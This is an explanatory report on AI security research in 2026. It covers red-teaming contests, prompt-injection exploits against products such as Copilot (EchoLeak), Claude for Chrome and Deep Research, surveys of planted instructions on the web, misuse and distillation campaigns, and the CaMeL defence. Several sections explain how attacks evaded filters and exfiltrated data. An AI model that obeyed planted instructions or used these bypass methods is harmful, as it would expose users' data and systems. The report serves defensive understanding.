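The companies whose models are attacked help pay for the contests. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the Arena paper, along with staff from the British and American government institutes. After the 2025 contest, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request, so readers could not tell how those models had performed.

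In return, Gray Swan gives each company the successful attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, which the company can use to make later versions more robust. A company that trains on this data may improve most against attacks like those in the benchmark, so its score could rise faster than its resistance to new attacks. Gray Swan reduces this problem by keeping most of the attack texts private and running new contests to replace old ones. The two government institutes receive all the data and can analyze it themselves.

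Developers also choose which results to emphasise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the summary of its system card highlighted the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Both findings can be true because the system card covers several tests, and a model can improve on one but get worse on another.

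OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-5.5. According to VentureBeat, the company reported a single score for resistance to known attacks, which fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic tested four kinds of use against an attacker that adapts, and reported that coding results had gotten worse. A shared benchmark run by an outside company is valuable partly because it makes such differences in reporting matter less, even if developers still publish many of the scores themselves.

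### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the Arena contest with new scenarios and models, including rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and has released a second version of the prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the benchmark, so it presumably did better than Opus 5 had in July.

Old attacks become less effective as models improve. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, reports a near-zero attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview on the ART benchmark, even after 100 attempts. A year earlier, ten attempts were enough to break nearly every scenario for most models. Only a new contest can show whether people can still find other attacks that work.

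Contestants could still hijack all 24 models in Hazard Hunt, a contest from late November 2026 listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range was as wide in the Arena contest, but the two contests set different tasks, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much models have improved.

The largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened in October 2026 with the relaunch of Gray Swan's platform. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its $300,000 in prizes. Reflection also entered Beam as a target. Participants attacked models running in production agent software, the kind companies provide to customers. This should make the results more realistic than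 those from simulated tools alone, because the software around a model can add protections or weaknesses.

Attacking such systems takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, and that the company has to work to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking. If the best attackers leave, success rates will fall even if the models have not improved. Gray Swan could check for this by including a few older models in every new contest, since attacks on those models should succeed about as often as before if the participants are equally skilled.

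## Demonstrations against AI products in use

Most contests test agents in simulated inboxes and offices. Security researchers also attack products that customers already use, usually on accounts they set up for the purpose. They call such a demonstration a proof of concept. When an attack works, they normally tell the company privately and publish their findings after it has fixed the product.

A single successful demonstration proves that an attacker could make the product do harm despite its filters and permissions. It does not show how often the attack would work on other people's accounts, or whether anyone has tried. The researchers choose the account's settings, revise the attack until it works, and seldom publish their failures.

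*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four teams that broke AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. Agents may have become less secure that summer, or more people may have been looking for weaknesses, so we can't tell whether security is getting worse by counting published demonstrations.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. To answer a question, it can search the user's emails and any files the user is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the user an email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

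*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The email contained a prompt injection worded like ordinary business correspondence. It did nothing until the user asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the planted instructions and included confidential details from those documents in its answer.

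Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the details out. Its answers could refer to outside content, such as an image, which the user's program fetched automatically when it displayed the answer. The request for that content carried the stolen details to the attacker, so the user didn't have to click on anything. The email still worked only if the user was using Copilot, although EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click".

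Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this attack: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which websites the program could contact. The attack exploited a gap in each. Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons, but an attacker who can test each layer separately can still defeat them one by one.

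Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral call the repairs "emergency patches", although by their timeline the fix came about four months after the report. They write that Copilot now removes some links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from some of Copilot's work. Excluding them is safer but makes Copilot less useful to people whose work arrives by email.

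Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in the vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, but it did so three days after the advisory appeared, so its entry adds little to Microsoft's statement. A victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and Microsoft was much better placed than its customers to search for past attacks.

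Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was "real-world" in that the product was real, but no attacker is known to have used it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, calling it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated on a dozen products.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

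Willison calls the condition behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to this kind of theft if it can read private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Copilot had all three. The theft would not work against an assistant that reads only the user's own documents, because outsiders could not give it instructions, or against one that reads outside emails but has no private data to steal.

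The condition is useful because a buyer can check it without knowing how well the model resists prompt injection. But it is harder to apply than it sounds, because the routes by which data can leave are easy to overlook. Copilot had no email tool, and Microsoft had tried to block outside links. In an August 2026 demonstration against another assistant, data left through Google Drive's ordinary sharing function.

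It also covers only theft, not harms like the resignation letter in the Atlas case. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, got Google's Gemini in Chrome to delete servers in a test victim's cloud account and Microsoft's Edge to corrupt a database. An agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to change things can do this kind of damage even if it cannot send data to the attacker.

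### A browser assistant that accepted forged clicks

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that reads web pages and acts on them through accounts the user is signed in to. In May 2026, Manifold Security told Anthropic that another extension could start some of the assistant's tasks by imitating a click. The assistant checked which task the click had selected but not whether a person had clicked, according to The Hacker News (2026).

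The attack worked only if the user had already installed a malicious extension that could run on Claude's website, and the attacker could choose only from nine built-in tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user had to approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran immediately. The Hacker News describes how an attacker could start these tasks but not how the attacker could collect the results, so Manifold demonstrated less than Aim had with EchoLeak.

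Anthropic had introduced the list of nine tasks to fix an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let an extension give Claude any instruction. The list greatly reduced what an attacker could ask for, but the assistant still accepted commands from a web page without checking who had issued them.

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report, ClaudeBleed. By 9 June, it had marked ClaudeBleed as resolved. Manifold found the same code in the version released in July, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension. By 14 July, Anthropic had not fixed the flaw or published an advisory. Manifold said the fix would take one line of code.

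In August, Anthropic moved the assistant from beta to general release. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that with all safeguards on, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The announcement does not mention forged clicks. Manifold's attack started a task that Anthropic had written instead of tricking the model with hidden instructions, so it worked whichever Claude model was running, and even perfect results on these tests would not rule it out. The new safeguards compare each action with what the user asked for, and they would presumably treat a forged click as the user's request.

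Zenity's August demonstrations did rely on hidden instructions. Its researchers sent a prepared email to a test account and asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the inbox. The attack copied the contents of the victim's Gmail, shared the whole Google Drive with the attacker and took over three other accounts, even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic measured how often attacks from a particular collection succeeded, while Zenity needed only one successful attack from outside it. Notebookcheck also doesn't report which Claude model or extension version Zenity attacked, so it is unclear from its account whether the August safeguards were in place.

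Zenity informed all five companies whose browsers or assistants it had attacked. Some released patches, and others said the behaviour was intended. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, blocked its assistant from reading files on the user's computer, but Zenity bypassed the block twice.

### Connected tools and false memories

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature browses the web for a long time and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail, which gives it all three parts of Willison's condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email made Deep Research find private information in the inbox and send it out while browsing.

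The theft would have been hard for a company to notice. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data left from there without passing through the user's computer or the employer's network. Software that monitors them for leaks could have missed it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware, the security company that found it, published its work in September 2025.

The researchers reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests. That figure measures how reliably a finished attack worked on an account they had prepared, so it cannot be compared with success rates from contests.

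A connection between two devices can also be the weak point. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on a computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman reports that a malicious browser extension able to control Claude's website could also send commands through Dispatch, even from someone's home computer to a work laptop signed in to the same account. In the demonstration, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package but went ahead after the researchers, posing as the user, reassured it. The package only opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run a program.

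Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported this in May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and chose to retire Dispatch instead of repairing it, with a target date of the end of October. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) covered the finding in November. Retiring Dispatch removes this route, but Weizman argues that other Claude products share the same design, because they treat a signed-in web session as proof that the user wants a command to run.

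Attacks on an agent's memory can do harm long after the attacker has gone. Zenity found a way to plant false entries in a browser's history, which the assistant later read as facts about the user. The entries stayed until someone deleted the history by hand, and a user who closed the malicious page and saw nothing wrong would have had no reason to do that. This is data poisoning on a small scale, except that the false information goes into the records an agent consults, not the model's weights.

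### Coding assistants

A coding assistant reads files that strangers wrote, such as projects from a public repository, and runs commands on a computer that may hold passwords and access keys. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, an attacker could use a hostile repository to steal the developer's Anthropic API key, a secret code that lets software use a customer's account and bill it.

The attack worked because Claude Code acted on the repository's settings before asking the developer whether to trust the repository. Anthropic published an advisory, CVE-2026-21852, and fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. The attack did not require the model to obey planted text, so the company could fix it like an ordinary bug, by making Claude Code ask about trust before acting on the settings.

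Weizman says that Claude Code's Remote Control feature, which lets a web session run commands on the user's computer, is open to the same attack as Dispatch. If so, a browser extension could take control of the assistant even if the user avoids hostile repositories. Because Remote Control is meant to run commands from the web, Anthropic would have to decide how the user should prove that a command is genuine.

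### Software that runs the models

Running an open-weight model requires a program that loads it and passes requests to it. In 2024, the security company Wiz reported a serious flaw of a familiar kind, CVE-2024-37032, in Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. Ollama failed to check some of the data that came with a downloaded model, so an attacker could overwrite files on the computer and take it over. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34.

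Programs meant only for local use often assume that a request from the same computer is safe. A browser agent can break that assumption because it runs on the user's computer but takes in text from the web. In one of Zenity's demonstrations, an attacker used a flaw in the browser agent Comet to reach Ollama and a related program, Open WebUI, on the victim's machine and gain remote control of the machine.

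Model files can themselves be dangerous. Many older ones use pickle, a general format for saving data in the Python programming language, which can include instructions that run when someone opens the file. Opening such a file can give an attacker control of the computer, even if the model is never run. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them, which prevents this attack but doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights. Hidden code is much easier to find than a backdoor, because a scanner can look for instructions that don't belong in a model file.

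### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

AI companies also use ordinary business software from other suppliers. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic was using. Cathedral's founders had worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting department.

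According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the systems as sales, human resources and IT. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of internal information from these areas.

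Anthropic said that the intruders did not reach its models' weights, its source code or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies agree that the intrusion happened but disagree about how much it mattered and whether it was proper. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. The confirmed facts support Anthropic on national security, since salaries and sales records matter much less to it than model weights do. But Anthropic is the only source for what the agents failed to reach.

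This case differs from the other demonstrations because Cathedral entered a working company's systems and reached information about real people. That makes it better evidence of how the defences, including monitoring, perform in practice, but also much harder to justify than a test on the researcher's own account. It doesn't show that Claude can be hijacked, but it bears indirectly on model security because internal messages could help a more determined intruder impersonate a colleague and get closer to the model weights.

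Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. Even an AI developer that protects its weights very carefully can depend on the security of the firm that supplies its sales software.

### Checking a security company's claims

Many of the companies that publish these findings sell protection against the flaws they report, which is a reason to check their claims rather than dismiss them. For example, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described a flaw in Chrome's AI features and recommended the company's own secure browser on the same page. Google fixed the flaw, which also has a public record.

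That record is a CVE entry, the standard public listing for a software vulnerability. A product's maker often issues the CVE number itself, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, and an entry from the maker is strong evidence that the flaw was real. Microsoft's entry lists the report as confirmed and an official fix as available. But many flaws never get an entry, particularly in online services that a company can repair without any action by customers.

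Confirmation can be uneven, as with Forever Security's work on browser assistants. The company reported that one malicious extension could take over AI features in five products. The table uses details from The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), and the rewards listed are those Forever Security says it received.

| Product | CVE entry | Severity (out of 10) | Reward |
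|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | CVE-2026-0628 | 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | CVE-2026-55945 | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | None | None | $7,000 |
| Opera Neon | None | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | None | None | $600 |

Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because the extension could both control the agent and read files, yet Comet has no entry. The $7,000 reward suggests that Perplexity took the report seriously, but that figure also comes from Forever Security. For Comet, Opera Neon and Claude, readers have to rely mostly on Forever Security's own account. The attack also requires the victim to have already installed the attacker's extension, a condition the headline leaves out.

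Severity scores need the same care. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no action by the user and could expose highly confidential data. Microsoft judged that it could also affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the database judged that it could do neither. Counting the effect on other systems would by itself raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6 under the scoring formula. Neither score measures how often the attack would succeed. When a security company scores its own discovery, as Manifold did when it gave the forged click 7.7, the score is part of the company's claim.

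A news report adds independent evidence only if the reporter checked something. The Hacker News did this in July by unpacking Claude's extension and finding the code that Manifold had described. Readers can also check dates, which matter because companies change these products every few weeks. Borah (2026), whose employer Akto sells security for AI agents, warned in September in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that 11.2% of prompt injections still succeeded against Claude in Chrome, but in August Anthropic had already reported rates of 0% to 0.3% for its newer models on a harder test.

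## Attacks recorded outside research

AI developers, security companies, governments and academics keep records of attacks on AI systems. Each record covers only the attacks its keeper could see and chose to publish, so even together the records are far from complete.

### Where the records come from

Developers publish threat reports about people they caught misusing their models. A developer has the account details and conversations, so it can follow an attack closely, but it sees only its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse. Threat reports also reveal little about open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

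In a web scan, researchers search archived copies of public pages for instructions planted for AI agents. They know how many pages they searched, so they can calculate the share that contain such instructions. Scans miss emails, private documents and pages behind a login, and they seldom show whether an agent read the instructions.

Incident databases collect events that victims or journalists have made public, so they have the same gaps as that reporting. Court records can contain evidence that both sides have examined, but only after investigators have found a suspect, and a charge remains an accusation until the verdict.

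### Planted instructions on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful rate, about eight pages with planted instructions per million web addresses searched. The team searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, but the team confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

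Traps for AI agents are still rare on the web, at eight pages in a million, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. The true number is higher because the search behind this figure could miss unusual wording and other languages, and a site can show its instructions only to AI agents.

The team used two more search tools to expand its collection to 15,387 instructions. Site operators had placed 78% of these on their own sites, and most of the instructions were not attacks on ordinary users. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose.

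| Purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many site owners seem to be using prompt injection to fend off programs that copy their content. Only 13 instructions were attempts at the kind of theft that researchers demonstrated with EchoLeak, but another 157 were meant to make the AI system run commands, some of which would have deleted files or databases.

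In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly versions of the same archive. It too found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results and a few crude attempts at theft, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many cases there were, so the scan does not show how common they were, and the increase could amount to very few pages.

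An average over the whole web can understate the risk, because attackers can put their pages where agents are likely to look. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns that pushed fraudulent sites up the search results. One site was disguised as documentation for a software package and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with instructions for AI systems to treat it as genuine.

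### Whether any agent obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found by giving the pages containing them to 13 models. They presented each page in four formats and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while closed models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

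Some of the low rates are misleading because between a fifth and a quarter of the runs in which models received a page's full code ended in an error, as the page was too long for some models to process. The models also had no tools, so the test measured how often planted text changed a summary, not how often it would make an agent spend money or delete files.

Very roughly, a model that summarised random web pages would obey a planted instruction once in eight million pages. This estimate is useful mainly for comparison with the contests, where people could revise an attack until it worked and succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Most planted instructions on the web are crude, and nearly all of them come from a few templates.

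In a test closer to real use, Zscaler gave an agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models on the fake documentation. The agent paid when running on four of them, two from Meta and two from Google. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

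Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but the only agent known to have paid was its own, in a sandbox with no real money. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount requested on the page. Because payments to the wallet are visible whether or not a victim noticed, this suggests that no other agent paid in cryptocurrency. Agents could still have paid by card, which the page also accepted. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the site was also meant to cheat human programmers.

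Neither the two web scans nor Zscaler identified a victim whose agent had obeyed a planted instruction.

Criminals are at least preparing to use indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums offer tools that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider notice in August. The advertisements don't show that the tools work or that anyone has bought them, and Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would even read the instructions in one of the sample PDFs.

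Proofpoint, which sells protection against such attacks, also says that criminals have targeted AI systems less than many security leaders expected. It guesses that deceiving people still works too well for criminals to need a new method. It does cite one earlier case, found by Unit 42 on a live site, in which a scam page carried instructions meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The instructions targeted a company's own screening, so they could have worked without a user's agent reading the page.

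### Misuse by people who got past safeguards

Developers have much better evidence about misuse of their own models because they can read the conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used the model to target about 30 organisations, breaking into a few of them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) lists cases of spying and weapons software among them, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) describes another case. The 1.8 million figure measures how widely the hackers searched, which may be very different from how much they found.

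The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that a group Anthropic links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Some of these organisations appeared only in the group's plans, so the total is not a count of victims.

AI seems to have helped the attackers mainly by saving them labour. In several cases, AI agents did much of the work of finding weaknesses and taking data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth the AI added, but this is difficult because nobody can observe how the same attackers would have done without it.

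These cases are also an imperfect record of jailbreaks. The Russia-linked group used Claude to register web domains and set up hosting, tasks that look ordinary when their purpose is hidden. A safeguard could work as designed and still allow them. Laboratory tests mostly use plainly harmful requests, so they don't measure this kind of misuse.

Outsiders can do little to check the details. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but The Pioneer's account, for example, relies entirely on the company's report. A company has little reason to invent misuse of its own product, so the basic admissions are credible. But it can report only the attackers it caught, and it has some interest in making them seem formidable.

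Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, which are Anthropic's most capable and most heavily guarded. Their safeguards may partly explain this. However, Fable 5 had been available only since June, while the report covers nine months, and Anthropic may not yet have noticed some of the more recent misuse.

Criminals in general may still be slow to adopt these tools. Sophos, a security company that monitors underground forums, found that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their methods for deceiving people. But it had also seen more offers since January 2026 to hire specialists who could do this for them.

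### Alleged distillation campaigns

The largest numbers in these records concern distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

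Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. Anthropic's account is specific enough to be credible, but the post does not include the underlying records. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the total, but 150,000 well-chosen answers might be more useful to a developer than millions of routine ones.

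The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet against Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News, puts one Alibaba operation that Anthropic disclosed in September at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total.

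In September, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI (2026) supported these accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. It is the strongest support from outside the accusing companies, although the agencies may have relied partly on what those companies told them.

The advisory also gets at least one detail wrong. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after mid-2025, and according to the advisory, DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. This error is a reason not to rely on the lists of copied models, though it doesn't refute the broader accusation. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategies, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse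 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a normal technique that American companies also use, and that some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back competitors.

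Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to hidden identities, broken terms of use and evasion of regional restrictions, whereas Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as one about where theft ends and standard practice begins. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the fraudulent accounts.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model produces before its answer. Anthropic can measure only the data collected by distillers it recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if some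 distillers learned to avoid detection. Claude's final answers can still serve as training data.

### Poisoned packages, insiders and stolen weights

AI developers use the same public software packages as other programmers, so an attacker can reach them by tampering with a package. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported that malware in a package on npm, a public store of JavaScript code, manipulated AI-based detection. In February 2026, the magazine reported that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, targeted developers through npm and AI tools. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents, Supply Chain Attacks, and Critical Flaws Define the Week* (2026) mentions further npm incidents in August.

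Such attacks don't require a weakness in any model, but they matter to AI security because a programmer's computer can give an attacker access to more important systems. An attacker who has reached one programmer's computer would still usually have to get through several more defences to reach a frontier company's weights or training data.

An insider may already be past some of those defences. TechSpot reported the arrest on 9 October 2026 of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. The accusation remains unproven, but it concerns a risk that refusal training and filtering can't reduce, because an employee with access to a building or a file server doesn't need to get anything past the model.

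No company is publicly known to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is moderately reassuring, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might not notice the theft. A company that did notice might have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose it.

### Few attacks, poor detection or silence

Prompt injection shows the widest gap between tests and incidents. Contestants hijacked every model in the Arena contest, yet the web scans found few serious attempts and no confirmed victims. Data poisoning appears to show a similar gap. In the laboratory, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but threat reports and web scans are not designed to find poisoned training data. Distillation shows the opposite pattern, with huge campaigns on record but little public measurement of how much they helped the copier.

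Who holds the evidence partly explains this pattern. A developer can see distillation and misuse in its own logs, but the victim of a hijacked assistant may see only a broken image, as in EchoLeak. The victim's employer may see nothing if the data leaves from the AI company's servers, as in ShadowLeak. If one hijack in 100 became public, there would be about a 50% chance that none of 70 hijacks became public, and a 5% chance that none of 300 did.

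Incentives also affect which attacks companies disclose. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and argued in its February post that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for them, so it had a reason to publicise the campaigns. A business whose assistant leaked customer data would gain much less from announcing the leak.

Serious attacks on the public web are probably still rare. Scans can find the instructions attackers plant even if victims notice nothing, and most of what they find is crude. Proofpoint's account of criminals who still prefer to deceive people also suggests that such attacks are rare. Outsiders can't scan email or private documents, however, so many attacks there could be going undetected. The lack of known backdoor attacks is the weakest evidence that attacks are rare, since a backdoor causes no incident until someone uses its trigger.

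Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated. Agents can now do more for users, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and attackers can use their own agents to make attacks cheaper.

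## Tests of defences built into the system around the model

A developer can limit the harm a hijacked agent does without making the model harder to fool. Similarly, a shop can cap the refunds its staff may give, and the cap holds even when a customer deceives one of them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends similar limits for agents because OpenAI expects some attacks to succeed.

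*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these defences system-level, to distinguish them from training, which changes the model, and filtering, which changes what the model reads. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the trained defences and filters they tested. A system-level rule can be more reliable because it does not have to interpret the attacker's text. For example, a program that checks whether a recipient is on an approved list gives the same answer however persuasive the email is.

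### How CaMeL handles a request

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. One plans the task and never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and is the only part of the system that can use tools.

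In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and send him the time of a meeting. The planning model receives this request but not the messages. It writes a three-step plan: get the messages, have the second model extract Bob's address, and send the time to that address. The interpreter then carries out the steps in order.

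Suppose an attacker has posted a message telling AI assistants to send the team's files to an outsider. The message may fool the second model, but that model can only return a value for the interpreter to use as Bob's address. It can't add a step that sends files, because the planning model finished the plan before the interpreter fetched any messages. The same separation would have prevented the resignation letter in the Atlas case, since a plan for an out-of-office reply has no step that sends a letter to the chief executive.

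The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong address, so CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a rule and allows or blocks the call. A strict rule would refuse to send anything to an address taken from messages that outsiders can write. A looser rule might allow the meeting time to be sent but block a confidential report unless the recipient was among its permitted readers.

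### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to a plan and that the interpreter blocks every tool call that breaks a rule, but the agent's answers can still be false. Planted text can make the second model return a false summary of an email, and if the user believes it, the attacker has succeeded without any forbidden action.

The guarantee also depends on what the system trusts. CaMeL trusts the user's request and the output of some tools, so hostile text could reach the planning model if the user pasted it into the request. A forged request, like the clicks Manifold used against Claude for Chrome, would also reach the planning model.

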